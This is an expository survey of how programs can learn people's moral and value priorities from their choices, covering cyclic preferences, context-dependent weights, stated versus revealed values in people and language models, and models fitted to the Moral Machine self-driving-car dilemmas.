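She prefers road X to road Y because they are about equally safe and X is faster. She prefers Y to Z for the same reason. But Z is safer than X by 0.12, which exceeds her threshold, so she prefers Z to X, and her preferences form a cycle. Hüyük and colleagues give a similar example to show that a single reward function can't reproduce such choices.

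If a value system is a ranking of options, this driver doesn't have one. A route planner could still predict her choice between any two roads, but it couldn't identify a best road among all three. It would need an extra rule, such as comparing each road with the safest one available. That rule excludes X and selects Y.

### Priorities that change with context

An apparent refusal to trade may also be a change of weights between situations. *The price of not putting a price on love* (2016) reports three studies in which people avoided weighing money against loved ones, for example by not looking for cheaper options, and so spent more. They were more willing to consider trade-offs when the decision involved only money or only love. A program given only data on purchases for loved ones might infer that these people place no weight on cost.

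In their 2025 proposal, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues handle such changes by making the weights depend on the context c, such as whether a trip is for business or leisure:

A(c, e) = w₁(c)A₁(e) + … + wₘ(c)Aₘ(e).

The grounding stays the same in every context and for every person. One part of the program learns it from experts' comparisons, and another learns how each person's weights depend on features of the context. As in the train study, the program trains both parts together but gives priority to the grounding.

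The driver takes the city route only on days with early meetings. The program can fit one efficiency weight above 0.727 for those days and another below 0.727 for all other days, instead of a single weight of 0.36.

The danger is that a program could explain any choice by inventing enough contexts. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues note that an unrestricted model might give a person different weights at 9:00 and 9:01 a.m. They suggest limiting the number of contexts by clustering or by learning simple rules. They haven't yet built or tested the system, and it will need more data than a model with fixed weights. If a train passenger makes nine choices in a survey, splitting them between two contexts leaves only four or five for each.

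### Accuracy and readable weights

A neural network that can combine the value scores with any function could fit all of these patterns, including the punctual commuter's. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues consider this option but warn that it would seriously harm interpretability, and they prefer weights that depend on context. Other formulas also lose the weighted sum's computational advantage, because a rule such as "keep the average cell count above 5" applies only to the whole trajectory and can't be split into rewards for single steps.

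A lexicographic order is an attractive compromise because people can read it easily. "Need first, then benefit if the needs are within 65 days" is arguably clearer than weights of 0.0137 and 0.0086. When a weighted sum and a lexicographic order predict new choices equally well, which one to use should depend on the trades the program will have to make.

Researchers can also design questions that distinguish between the two models. Suppose the tunnel is less safe than the valley road by 0.1 and saves 1 unit of time. A driver who refuses it must have a safety weight above 0.91, if she has weights at all. If she still refuses when it saves 10 units, the weight must be above 0.99, and at 100 units, above 0.999. If she accepts at 10, she is willing to trade safety for time, and a weighted sum may describe her well. If she keeps refusing, the estimated weight will keep rising with the size of the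 offer, which suggests that it reflects the questions more than the driver. No series of offers can prove that she would refuse every larger one, but a route planner only has to handle time savings that real roads can provide.

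## Do stated value priorities match the values shown in behaviour?

A driver who refuses every such offer in a survey may still take the tunnel when she is late. A program can learn about her priorities from what she says matters to her, from what she chooses in hypothetical cases, and from what she does on the road. If these sources conflict, the program needs a way to choose which one to rely on.

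Economists call the preferences implied by people's actual choices "revealed preferences". Research on language models often applies the term to answers in imaginary dilemmas. *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?* (Chiu et al., 2025), for example, treats a model's answers to survey-style questions as its stated preferences and its choices in detailed scenarios as its revealed preferences.

### Apparent mismatches

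The driver in the two-route example can truthfully say that efficiency matters more to her and still take the highway. A researcher who labelled the highway "sustainable" and the city route "efficient" would record a gap between her words and her actions, even though her choice follows from her weights. A fair test would use the grounding to find which option ranks higher under her stated weights, then compare it with the one she chose. Most of the studies below instead label each option with a single value and count how often people or models pick it.

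Unreliable measurements also make stated and revealed priorities look less alike than they are. A standard formula in psychology describes the effect:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of measure 1 × reliability of measure 2).

Reliability here means how strongly a measure correlates with itself when it is repeated. If a questionnaire and a set of choices each have a reliability of 0.7, a perfect correlation between them would show up as 0.7, and a true correlation of 0.6 would show up as 0.42.

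### Questionnaires and human behaviour

Questionnaires predict behaviour better for some values than for others. *Values and Behavior* (Bardi and Schwartz, 2003) compared people's values with common, recurrent behaviours in three studies. Stimulation and tradition were strongly related to the behaviours that express them. The relation was moderate for hedonism, power, universalism and self-direction, and marginal for security, conformity, achievement and benevolence. Perhaps social pressure leads most people to conform and to help others regardless of their values, which would leave little variation in behaviour for a questionnaire to predict.

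In *Are value–behavior relations stronger than previously thought?*, Lee, Bardi and colleagues write that earlier research usually found weak to moderate relations between values and behaviour. They propose that the relation is stronger among people who consider a value important. If so, a program can learn something about how a person drives from a high rating for sustainability, but very little from the difference between two low ratings.

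In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) measured how closely people's ratings matched their hypothetical choices. They gave 47 people in the United States a 40-item questionnaire on Schwartz's ten basic values, followed by about 107 questions based on requests for advice on Reddit. Each question offered four actions, which language models had written to express four different values. The correlation between questionnaire scores and choices was 0.41, so the questionnaire accounted for about 17% (0.41²) of the variation in the choices.

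This estimate is very uncertain. It seems to compare the group's average rating of each value with the average share of choices that value received, which gives only ten data points. A correlation of 0.41 across ten points has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.3 to 0.8. Individual answers were also unreliable. When five of the questions were repeated in the same session with the options reordered, people gave the same answer 69.4% of the time, compared with 25% expected from guessing.

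The options may have influenced the result even more. On average, people and language models favoured the same values in these scenarios, with a correlation of 0.99. One explanation is that the actions written for some values were better advice. If the action written to express power usually makes a family quarrel worse, people who value power will avoid it too.

### Combining choices with written reasons

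*Value Inference in Sociotechnical Systems* recommends learning from people's actions together with their justifications, because questionnaire answers are often incomplete and hypothetical. Liscio, Siebert and colleagues (2024) developed a method for this in *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems*, extending a 2022 conference paper by Siebert and colleagues.

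The data came from a 2020 consultation on energy policy in the Dutch municipality of Súdwest-Fryslân. The 1,376 participants each divided 100 points among six policy options, and 876 of them wrote at least one reason for their choices. Four annotators identified the values in the 3,229 written reasons. Liscio and colleagues used the five most frequent values: cost-effectiveness, nature and landscape, leadership, cooperation, and self-determination.

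The program starts with a table that links a value to an option if at least 20 of the written reasons for that option mention the value. This is a crude grounding with scores of 0 and 1, and it is the same for everyone at first. A value's score for a participant is the number of points she gave to the options linked to it. The program ranks her values by these scores and then uses her written reasons to correct the ranking:

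1. If her reasons for two options mention different values, and the table links both values to both options, the program keeps only the links that match her reasons.
2. If her reason for an option mentions one value but not another that ranks higher, the program removes the higher value's link to that option.
3. If two values tie, a value she mentioned somewhere goes above one she never mentioned.

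Suppose a participant gives 60 points to letting residents organise their own energy and 40 to large-scale generation in a few places. She explains only the first choice, and mentions only self-determination.

| Value | Score from points alone | Score after her reason |
|---|---|---|
| Cost-effectiveness | 100 | 40 |
| Nature and landscape | 100 | 40 |
| Leadership | 60 | 60 |
| Cooperation | 60 | 60 |
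| Self-determination | 60 | 60 |

Rule 2 removes the links from cost-effectiveness and nature to the residents' option, so each of these two values loses 60 points. Rule 3 then puts self-determination first. Going by her points alone, she would have seemed to care more about cost-effectiveness and nature.

The rules are based on the philosopher Samuel Scheffler's view that valuing something includes treating it as a reason when deliberating. A value that influenced a choice should therefore appear in the explanation. But people often leave out what they take for granted. If the participant assumed that any sensible policy would be affordable, rule 2 would wrongly count her silence about cost as a lack of interest in it.

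To test the method, two evaluators read participants' choices and reasons and judged which of two values mattered more to each person. Where the evaluators agreed with each other, the combined rules matched their judgement 2.64 times as often as the points-only ranking did. A ranking based only on how often each value appeared in the reasons did almost as well as the combined rules.

However, the points-only ranking was easy to beat. The starting table links cost-effectiveness to all six options, so cost-effectiveness receives everyone's points and comes first in every such ranking. The evaluators had also read the participants' written reasons, and this favoured methods that use those reasons. Even so, the two evaluators agreed on only 122 of the 269 comparisons they both judged. Liscio and colleagues acknowledge that it would be better to ask the participants themselves.

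The second part of the method chooses which people to ask about conflicts between their points and their reasons. The program ranks each person's values once from points alone and once from reasons alone, then measures the distance between the rankings. Each pair of values adds 2 to the distance if the rankings put it in opposite orders, and 1 if it is tied in only one of them. With five values, the largest possible distance is 20, and the average was 8.0. The program would ask the people with the largest distances whether it had interpreted their reasons correctly.

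Liscio and colleagues simulated these conversations, using the annotators' labels as the answers. They trained a language model to recognise values in text, adding the labels for another 39 participants in each round. Choosing the participants with the largest distances worked no better than choosing them at random or choosing the texts for which the model's predictions were least certain.

One reason may be that the distance measure gave larger distances to people who had written little. Their written reasons produced rankings with many ties, and each tie adds to the distance even if nothing they wrote contradicts their choices. Counting only pairs of values ranked in opposite orders would measure real conflicts better.

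### Asking the same person again

Stated priorities can also seem to conflict with a choice that the person would have made differently on another day. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two imaginary patients should receive the only available kidney. Participants judged 60 pairs of patients in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the pairs appeared in every session, with the patients and their features in a new order. The analysis covered 19 people in the first study and 52 in the second.

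People departed from their own usual answer about 10–18% of the time on controversial pairs, and at most 1% of the time on pairs where nearly everyone agreed. Someone who answered 20 repetitions at random would depart from her more frequent answer about 41% of the time, so people were far from guessing. But someone who departs from her usual answer 14% of the time will give different answers on 24% of pairs of occasions (2 × 0.86 × 0.14).

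Haste doesn't seem to explain the reversals. On one controversial pair, answers that went against a participant's usual choice took 13.7 seconds on average, compared with 9.1 seconds for the others. Participants' answers were also less stable when the weights fitted to those answers gave the two patients similar scores. The Bradley-Terry model predicts more reversals in such cases, so these reversals are compatible with fixed priorities. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) distinguishes unstable preferences between actions from unstable preferences between values.

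To look for changes in how people decided, Boerstler and colleagues fitted a separate model to each session. In the second study, logistic models of the same person from two sessions agreed on 83% of all possible pairs of patients on average. Much of the disagreement came from having only 60 answers to learn from. When they generated answers from a fixed rule, models from different sessions still agreed on only 89% of pairs. Changes in people's answers may therefore explain only about 7 of the 17 percentage points of disagreement.

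Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, ran a similar study with 404 people who completed three to five sessions. On average, participants departed from their usual answer 6–20% of the time, depending on the pair. Agreement between models from different sessions fell slightly as the time between the sessions increased (correlation of −0.12).

Keswani and colleagues then split participants at the median on two measures: the stability of their answers and the stability of their fitted models. The 147 people who were stable on both measures gradually relied more on the features they considered most important. The 153 who were unstable on both kept changing how much weight they gave each feature. A neural network trained on one person's choices had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the unstable group than for the stable group. For the unstable group, errors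 also increased with time since training in three of four tests.

A person who comes to rely on fewer features when choosing may have clarified her priorities, or she may be tired. Keswani and colleagues argue that a program should adapt to the first kind of change and ignore the second, but choices alone don't show which has happened. Repeating questions within a session helps separate change from noise. If someone contradicts herself on 10% of repeated questions within a session and 25% between sessions, the extra 15 percentage points suggest a change. To find out whether her priorities changed or she was tired, a researcher would need to ask for her reasons.

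### Stated and chosen values in language models

Researchers have run similar comparisons on language models. Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025), in *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, combined 12 countries with 11 topics, such as health and religion, to make 132 settings. For each setting and each of 56 values, a model first stated how much it agreed with the value. In a separate task, it chose between an action that expressed the value and one that went against it. This gave 7,392 comparisons per model.

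| Model | Endorsed the value, chose against it | Rejected the value, chose in its favour | Total mismatches |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 626 | 427 | 14.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 802 | 284 | 14.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 903 | 203 | 15.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 415 | 729 | 15.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 497 | 695 | 16.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 789 | 413 | 16.3% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 36 | 1,385 | 19.2% |

The main measure in the study, the F1 score, makes the gap look larger:

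F1 = 2 × (values rejected both times) / (2 × (values rejected both times) + mismatches).

The score leaves out every case in which a model endorsed a value and then acted on it, although the models endorsed most values. GPT-3.5 Turbo therefore scored only 0.18, even though its answers matched 81% of the time. GPT-4o mini had the highest average score, 0.56, ranging from 0.47 for the Philippines to 0.67 for the United States. Shen and colleagues estimate that random answers would score about 0.3.

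Nearly all of GPT-3.5 Turbo's mismatches were in the same direction, which suggests that its questionnaire answers leaned towards disagreement rather than varying at random. Mislabelled actions could also account for many of the mismatches, because an action that doesn't express its intended value can make a consistent model look inconsistent. People from the relevant cultures checked a sample of 90 actions and judged 88% correct.

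In one reported mismatch, a model endorsed loyalty but chose to publicly criticise members of its religious group when it disagreed with them. The action's description contrasts this with "unwavering support for them in every instance". Many loyal people would reject that standard, so the mismatch may reflect a disagreement about what loyalty means.

Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, compared answers to 23 general questions with choices in specific situations. They estimated how often a model favoured a principle by asking each general question in ten different wordings. If q is that share and p is the share of specific choices that follow the principle, their two measures of the gap are

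D = |p − q|,

KL = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

A model that favours a principle in 90% of general answers and 50% of specific ones has a D of 0.4 and a KL divergence of 0.51. The average D was 0.37 for GPT-4.1 and 0.36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. The average KL divergence was 0.70 for GPT-4.1 and 0.42 for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

Some of these questions don't test consistency well. One general question is whether people prioritise looks over financial success when choosing partners. In the specific version, the model plays Peter and chooses between two women. A model can give one answer about people in general and choose differently as Peter without being inconsistent. Another general question is whether language models should avoid gender stereotypes about jobs. The specific version asks for a nurse's pronoun but offers only "she" and "he", so no single answer can be neutral.

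Chiu and colleagues focused on choices in their dataset, AIRiskDilemmas. *Mind the Gap* (2026), which examines how the way of asking affects the gap between stated and shown priorities, describes how the dataset was built. The dataset uses 16 values drawn from principles published by Anthropic and OpenAI. Claude 3.5 Sonnet expanded each of 1,040 yes-or-no questions into ten detailed dilemmas in which an AI system has to choose between two actions, and a language model identified the values behind each action. Chiu and colleagues found that more reasoning or a larger model from the same family generally left the priorities unchanged, but that the priorities depended on whether the outcomes affected humans. Stable choices don't show that a model would describe its priorities correctly if asked.

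Huang and colleagues gave their questionnaire and scenarios to ten language models as well as to people. Every pair of models made almost identical choices (correlations of at least 0.99), but the average correlation between the models' questionnaire scores and their choices was only 0.32. Rewording the prompts changed the questionnaire scores more than the choices, with an average relative variation of 9.3% compared with 2.5%.

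Four of the models then had to find the action that best matched a named value, and they succeeded 88.7% of the time. Accuracy fell when they were told to answer as a person who strongly held that value, by up to 6.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro on achievement. The models could usually recognise the intended meaning of an action, so a different understanding of the values probably doesn't explain most of their gap. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) tested this more directly by checking whether models changed their choices once the prompt named the values behind each action. Larger models and models with alignment training generally changed fewer choices.

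The newest models in these comparisons date from 2025, so the figures may not apply to current ones. The scenarios also test only what a model selects from a short list. A model might act differently as an agent with tools and a long task.

### Finding the cause of a mismatch

Suppose a driver says that sustainability matters most to her but takes the city route, which burns more fuel. The table lists five possible explanations, the evidence a program should rely on in each case, and a way to test each one.

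| Explanation | Evidence to rely on | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Weakness of will: she means to take the highway but gives in to impatience | Her statement, if the program is meant to help her; her behaviour, if it is meant to predict her | Let her commit to a route the evening before |
| Constraint: she has to drop off a child in the city | Her behaviour, but only among the routes open to her | Compare days with and without the errand |
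| Wrong grounding: she thinks the shorter route burns less fuel, or means something else by "sustainability" | Neither, until the program knows what she means and believes | Ask which route is more sustainable, and why |
| Noise: she was distracted, or the routes are almost equal for her | The average of many choices and answers | Repeat the question on the same day and on other days |
| Socially desirable answers: she says what she thinks others want to hear | Her behaviour | Ask again anonymously |

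These explanations can overlap, and some of the tests are ambiguous. If she chooses the highway the evening before and the city route in the morning, she may have given in to impatience, or she may have learned overnight that she has an early meeting. To tell which, the program would have to compare mornings on which nothing relevant had changed. Even then, calling the morning choice a weakness assumes that the evening choice better reflects her values. Observing her for longer won't solve this problem of separating values from irrationality, which Armstrong and Mindermann describe.

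The quickest tests should come first. Repeating a question takes a few seconds, and asking her to compare the two routes on sustainability alone takes little longer. A program should do both before concluding that she lacks willpower or is hiding her real priorities.

For language models, the purpose of the measurement makes it clearer which evidence to use. Someone deciding whether to let a model manage a team's work needs to know what it will do, so its behaviour in similar tasks is better evidence than its answers to a questionnaire. Gu and colleagues suggest that small details of a situation determine which principle a model applies. If so, a single list of value weights may describe the model poorly, and the weights would have to vary with context, as Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues propose for people.

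## What do models fitted to self-driving-car dilemmas show about moral learning?

The Moral Machine, a website that opened in 2016, collected far more moral choices than any survey described so far. Visitors decided what a self-driving car should do when its brakes fail and somebody will die whichever way it goes. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) analysed 39.61 million decisions by 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories. Other researchers have since used the data to test how a program could learn people's moral priorities from a few answers.

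### The dilemmas and the estimates

In each dilemma, the car either stays on course or swerves, and this choice determines which of two groups of one to five characters dies. There are 20 kinds of character, including a girl, an old man, a doctor, a criminal and a dog.

The dilemmas varied nine factors. Six describe the characters: species (humans or pets), number, age, gender, fitness and social status. The other three are whether the characters are passengers or pedestrians, whether the pedestrians are crossing legally, and whether saving a group requires the car to swerve. Each session had 13 dilemmas, with two focused on each character factor and one completely random. The site randomized the other three factors in every dilemma.

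Awad and colleagues estimated the effect of each factor by conjoint analysis, a standard method for separating the influences on a choice between options that differ in several ways. Their measure, the average marginal component effect (AMCE), is

AMCE = P(spared, with the attribute) − P(spared, with the opposite attribute),

averaged over all the other factors. It runs from −1 to 1. The strongest effects were for sparing humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. The effect for age was 0.49, which means that visitors spared the younger side about 75% of the time when one side was young and the other old.

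An AMCE is not a value weight, because like any pooled percentage it can't distinguish a mild preference that everyone shares from a strong one that only some people hold. It also depends on which dilemmas people saw. *ConjointNet* (2025), which fits a neural network to 15 million of the decisions, points out that the site didn't fully randomise its dilemmas, although conjoint analysis requires it.

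Awad and colleagues also sorted 130 countries into three clusters by their nine effects. The preference for sparing the young was weaker in the "Eastern" cluster, which includes Japan and Indonesia, and stronger in the "Southern" cluster, which includes Latin America. Many of these differences were in strength rather than direction. *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026) reports that Japan had the weakest preference of all 130 countries for sparing more lives, with an effect of 0.374. That effect still means that Japanese visitors spared the larger group about 69% of the time.

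Awad and colleagues warn policymakers that the visitors, who were volunteers, may not represent their countries. They defend the data by noting that countries culturally closer to the United States also gave answers more similar to American ones (correlation 0.49). This supports comparisons between countries better than it supports any one country's figures, because a site that attracted the same unusual sort of person everywhere could produce the correlation even if every national average were wrong. Among the 492,921 visitors who answered a survey about themselves, none of six characteristics, such as age, income and religiosity, reversed any of the nine preferences. Reweighting the sample to match a country's population would therefore probably leave the directions of the preferences unchanged, unless people who visit such sites differ from others in ways the survey didn't cover.

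### Would people rather the car ignored age and gender?

Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, argue that some of these preferences exist only because visitors had to choose. They asked 2,352 people in the United States and Britain how self-driving cars should treat, for example, men and women. One group had to say whom the car should kill, while the other could also answer that the car should treat both equally.

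The first group's answers closely matched the Moral Machine's worldwide results. Since the samples roughly represented both countries by age, gender and ethnicity, this match also partly eases the worry about volunteers. But the second group overwhelmingly chose equal treatment. For gender, 87.7% of the first group would save women, while 97.9% of the second group wanted men and women treated equally.

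In their reply, Awad and colleagues object that the first two options mentioned killing and the third did not, which made the third sound better. Bigman and Gray had anticipated this in a second study of 843 people, where the third option was to decide who lives and who dies without considering the feature in question. Support for it was still 92.6% on gender, 88.8% on fitness and 84.7% on social status. However, Awad and colleagues point out that the new wording lowered support by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions. On lawfulness, a small majority (53.1%) now preferred to spare people who obeyed the law.

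Awad and colleagues also had unpublished data from 585,531 visitors who set a slider for each factor after finishing their dilemmas. The midpoint, which meant equal treatment, was the most common answer for gender, fitness, social status, passengers against pedestrians, and swerving. For species, number, age and lawfulness, most people moved the slider towards the preference found in the dilemmas. Social status was the only factor on which the slider answers clearly contradicted the dilemma answers.

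The sliders may understate the wish for equality, because each started at a position estimated from the visitor's own choices. Someone who moved a slider only part way to the middle would still seem to have a preference. Even so, under both methods, most people don't want cars to consider gender, fitness or status. The results differ on age, with about 80% of Bigman and Gray's participants wanting children and elderly people treated equally, while the slider users tended to favour the young.

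A program that learns value systems can't represent a preference for equal treatment if it scores only who survives. Suppose it scores the outcome in which a woman survives at 1.0 and the one in which a man survives at 0.8. A car that ignores gender is like one that tosses a coin, and a model that scores a gamble by the average of its outcomes gives the coin toss 0.9. No choice of weights can make the toss score higher than both outcomes, so the weights can't explain why somebody would prefer it to either. The grounding would need another value, fairness of procedure, which scores how the car decides as well as who survives. The Moral Machine also gave visitors no way to express that value, or a refusal to trade one life for another.

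### Certain deaths and small risks

The dilemmas are also unrealistic. Scientific American's *Survey Polls the World* notes that the starkest form of the dilemma is rare. In the Moral Machine, there is no uncertainty about who everyone is or who will die. Awad and colleagues accept that this is technologically unrealistic but say it kept the project manageable.

They answer the objection that such cases hardly ever happen with what they call the statistical trolley problem. They told Inside Science that, over millions of ordinary situations, a car's driving style will lead to more deaths among either cyclists or passengers. For example, a car that gives cyclists more room shifts risk towards its passengers, even if it never encounters a dilemma.

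This shows that trade-offs between road users are real, but weights fitted to dilemmas may not apply to ordinary driving. In Baron and Leshner's wheat study, people who ruled out any harm often approved a tiny risk of it. Similarly, someone who would never swerve into a cyclist might accept a tiny increase in risk to cyclists. Asking people about ordinary driving would be a better way to learn the weights they use there.

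### Predicting a person from eight answers

*A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2018) presents a method for learning an individual's weights from their answers to the dilemmas. A typical visitor answered only 13 dilemmas, too few to estimate a separate weight for each character. The model therefore describes characters by features they share and also uses other people's answers.

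It first represents each outcome by a list Θ of 24 counts, covering the 20 characters and circumstances such as crossing on a red light. A table A of zeros and ones turns these into counts of 18 abstract features:

F(Θ) = AΘ.

If two old men and an old woman survive, the feature "old" has a count of 3 and "female" a count of 1. A person's score for the outcome is the weighted sum of the feature counts,

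u(Θ) = w₁F₁(Θ) + … + w₁₈F₁₈(Θ),

and the Bradley-Terry model turns the difference between the scores for swerving and staying into the probability that she makes the car swerve. The table A acts as a grounding that the researchers wrote by hand and applied to everyone. The weights differ from value weights in that they can be negative and needn't sum to 1.

The second part of the model links people together. Each person's weights come from a normal distribution for her group, which might be a country or a culture:

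wᵢ ~ Normal(w^g, Σ^g).

Here wᵢ is the list of person i's weights, w^g is the group's average for each feature (its "norm"), and Σ^g describes how much members differ and which weights tend to vary together. A model like this, with individuals nested in groups, is called hierarchical. It allows everyone to differ a little, whereas the clustering methods described earlier assign each person to one of a few value systems.

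The program learns the individual weights, the norm and the spread together by Bayes' rule:

P(w, w^g, Σ^g | answers) ∝ P(answers | w) × P(w | w^g, Σ^g) × P(w^g) × P(Σ^g).

The first factor on the right is high for weights that make the observed answers probable, and the second is high for weights that are typical of the group. The last two factors represent the starting beliefs about the group.

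A simplified example shows why a few answers can be enough to estimate a person's weights. Suppose the group's average weight on youth is 1.0, with a standard deviation of 0.5. A new member's answers alone suggest a weight of 3.0, with a standard error of 1.5. Weighting each number by its precision gives an estimate of 1.2, so the program mostly treats her as a typical member until it has more answers from her. Her answers can also inform estimates of her weights on features she hasn't encountered. If weights on infants and on pregnant women have the same spread and a correlation of 0.8, learning that her weight on infants is 1.0 above average raises the estimate of her weight on pregnant women by 0.8.

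(The prior that the paper gives for Σ^g, called LKJ, covers only correlations. Anyone who codes the model would also have to choose a prior for how widely people's weights vary.)

To test the model, Kim and colleagues took the first 13 answers from each of 10,000 randomly chosen visitors. They drew samples of 4 to 128 people, trained four models on eight answers from each person, and compared how well the models predicted the other five.

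| Model | Weights on | Whose weights |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark 1 | 24 characters and circumstances | One set for everyone |
| Benchmark 2 | 18 features | One set for everyone |
| Benchmark 3 | 18 features | A separate set for each person, with no group |
| Hierarchical model | 18 features | A separate set for each person, linked by the group |

Benchmark 3 didn't improve as the sample grew, because it doesn't use one person's data to make inferences about another. The other three models did improve, and the hierarchical model improved steadily. Kim and colleagues attribute the hierarchical model's advantage over benchmark 2 to allowing for individual differences, and its advantage over benchmark 3 to its use of information about the group.

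The paper reports the accuracies only as a graph, and small gaps between the curves are uncertain. A single sample of 128 people has 640 test answers, enough to measure an accuracy of around 75% to within about 3 percentage points. The test also treated random visitors from anywhere in the world as one group, so it supports pooling people's answers but gives no evidence that countries have distinct norms.

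Kim and colleagues found further support in response times. In 22,451 answers from 1,727 Americans, people took longer when the model's prediction was close to 50%. This fits the idea that such dilemmas are hard because the two sides score about equally. But dilemmas with many characters also take longer to read, and choices between larger groups may be harder to predict, so the pattern could partly reflect the amount of information on the screen.

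The abstract of the published version presents the model as a way to build moral self-driving cars. Such a car would also need a rule for combining different people's weights, which Kim and colleagues leave to other work.

### A theory of how people learn morality

The hierarchical model comes from *Learning a commonsense moral theory* (2017), in which Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum ask how a child who sees a few people make a few decisions can learn principles that apply to strangers. Their answer has three parts.

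The first is a way to represent concern for others. Let Rᵢ be person i's own welfare. Someone who also cares about other people has the utility

Uᵢ = (1 − γᵢ)Rᵢ + γᵢ Σ αᵢⱼRⱼ,

where the sum runs over everyone else, γᵢ measures how much she cares about others in general, and αᵢⱼ how much she cares about person j. Instead of learning a separate αᵢⱼ for everybody she meets, she derives it from relationships:

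αᵢⱼ = φᵢⱼ + Σ wᵢᵖ fᵖ(i, j).

The function fᵖ is 1 if relationship p holds between i and j and 0 otherwise. The relationships are kinship, shared group membership, direct reciprocity (as between friends), indirect reciprocity (belonging to the same wider circle of cooperative people), and simply being a person. The weight on oneself determines γᵢ. The term φᵢⱼ represents personal feelings that no principle explains, such as a child's attachment to a caregiver.

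The second part is that children infer other people's weights from their behaviour, using the same kind of group distribution as Kim and colleagues' model. A child who has worked out that her uncle puts family first can predict how he will treat a cousin she has never seen him meet.

The third part explains how children set their own weights. In external alignment, they move their weights towards those of the people they care about. In internal alignment, they change their weights to fit their feelings, by minimising

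Σ (αᵢⱼ − Σ wᵢᵖ fᵖ(i, j))²,

where the outer sum runs over other people and each αᵢⱼ includes the personal feeling.

Suppose a girl gives weights of 0.5 to kin, 0.3 to her group and 0.2 to all people. She values a cousin in her group at 1.0, another member of the group at 0.5 and an outsider at 0.2. She then befriends the outsider, which raises his value by 0.6 to 0.8. If weights can't be negative, the best fit to these three values is now 0.35 for kin, 0 for her group and 0.65 for all people. One friendship has therefore raised the value of an outsider she has never met from 0.2 to 0.65.

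Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues ran simulations of 20 people who started out caring mainly about kin and their own group. When 25% of each generation became attached to a random person, the society came to favour impartial principles after three generations. When people mostly became attached to those they met often, the same change took about ten generations. Without internal alignment, attachments changed almost nothing. Attachments within the group didn't make an impartial society narrower again, although in separate simulations hatred of one person could narrow an individual's values.

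These results show what would happen if people learned this way. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues cite experiments in which children are sensitive to helpfulness and group membership, but their own main results are simulations. They also describe the exact formulas as provisional.

The Moral Machine model tests much less of the theory than its origins suggest. The theory's principles concern how the victims are related to the person deciding, but the model's features describe the victims themselves. Awad and colleagues didn't vary that relationship, so their data can't show how much weight anyone gives to family. The inferences are also made by a computer, about adults. Pooling data across people would help the computer predict their answers whether they had learned similar weights from their parents, inherited them or picked them up from films, so better predictions don't show how people acquired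 their values. Most visitors also answered over too short a period to show whether their values change. A direct test would follow children over several years, measure the moral weights that they and the people around them use, and check whether a new friendship with an outsider raises the weight the children give to other outsiders.

### Using a neural network to find missing principles

Kim and colleagues chose their 18 features by hand. In *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019) developed a way to find features such a list misses, and applied it to 15.2 million decisions between two groups of pedestrians.

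Their starting model gives a side the value

v = Σ uᵢlᵢ + Σ λₘfₘ,

where lᵢ is the number of characters of type i, uᵢ is the value of such a character, and each fₘ is 1 if a rule applies to that side. There were two rules, a penalty if saving the side means swerving and another if the side is crossing illegally. One set of weights applied to everyone.

The obvious way to improve a model is to look at the dilemmas where its predictions are furthest from people's answers. But if the answers contain noise with variance σ², the expected squared error is

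(true error)² + σ²,

so among millions of dilemmas the largest errors will mostly be noise. In the worst case here, 99.4% of 649 answers killed four humans to save a dog and three cats. In 44 similar dilemmas, between 11% and 26% did so. Chance can't plausibly explain such a difference among 649 independent answers, so something probably went wrong in collecting the data.

Agrawal and colleagues therefore trained a neural network on the same decisions and compared the simple model with the network's predictions. Because the network learns from many similar dilemmas at once, it smooths out oddities in any one of them. The procedure, which they call scientific regret minimisation, is as follows:

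1. Fit the simple model and the network.
2. Find the dilemmas where their predictions differ most.
3. Look for something these dilemmas have in common and add it to the simple model as a new feature.
4. Repeat until the two models predict about equally well.

The simple model and the network differed most when a human was crossing illegally, an animal was crossing legally, and saving the human meant swerving. In one such dilemma, the simple model predicted that 70% of people would let the human die. The network predicted 27%, and the true figure was 30%. In the simple model, the penalties for swerving and for crossing illegally had together outweighed the human's higher value, so Agrawal and colleagues added a rule in favour of saving humans over animals. In later rounds, they added rules for other contrasts, such as young against old, and for combinations of up to three features.

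| Model | Accuracy on new dilemmas |
|---|---|
| The two penalties only | 63.0% |
| Character values only | 71.9% |
| Both (the starting model) | 75.6% |
| With rules for six contrasts | 76.0% |
| Final model | 76.8% |
| Neural network | 76.8% |

The gain from 75.6% to 76.8% is about one more correct prediction in 80. It is small partly because people disagree. Predicting the majority's answer to every dilemma would be right only 80.4% of the time, and that figure is slightly too high because the majority is calculated from the same answers it is used to predict. A model with separate weights for each person, like Kim and colleagues', could in principle do better than 80.4%.

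The method's main achievement was to find patterns that a weighted sum misses. Agrawal and colleagues tested three of them in preregistered experiments, for which they recruited 2,086 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a site for paid online tasks:

- **Criminals.** People saved a criminal rather than a dog less often than they saved other humans, by 11% to 28%. The rule in favour of humans didn't seem to cover criminals.
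- **Children who cross illegally.** In a weighted sum, adding a woman to both sides of a choice between a girl and an old woman changes nothing. But if the girl's side was crossing illegally, people penalised it more once there was an adult on it. Three of the four predicted effects were statistically significant.
- **Unclear cases.** Without a crossing signal, people treated a man or a large person in the car's path almost as if he were crossing illegally. They gave a woman or an athlete more benefit of the doubt. All four predicted effects were significant.

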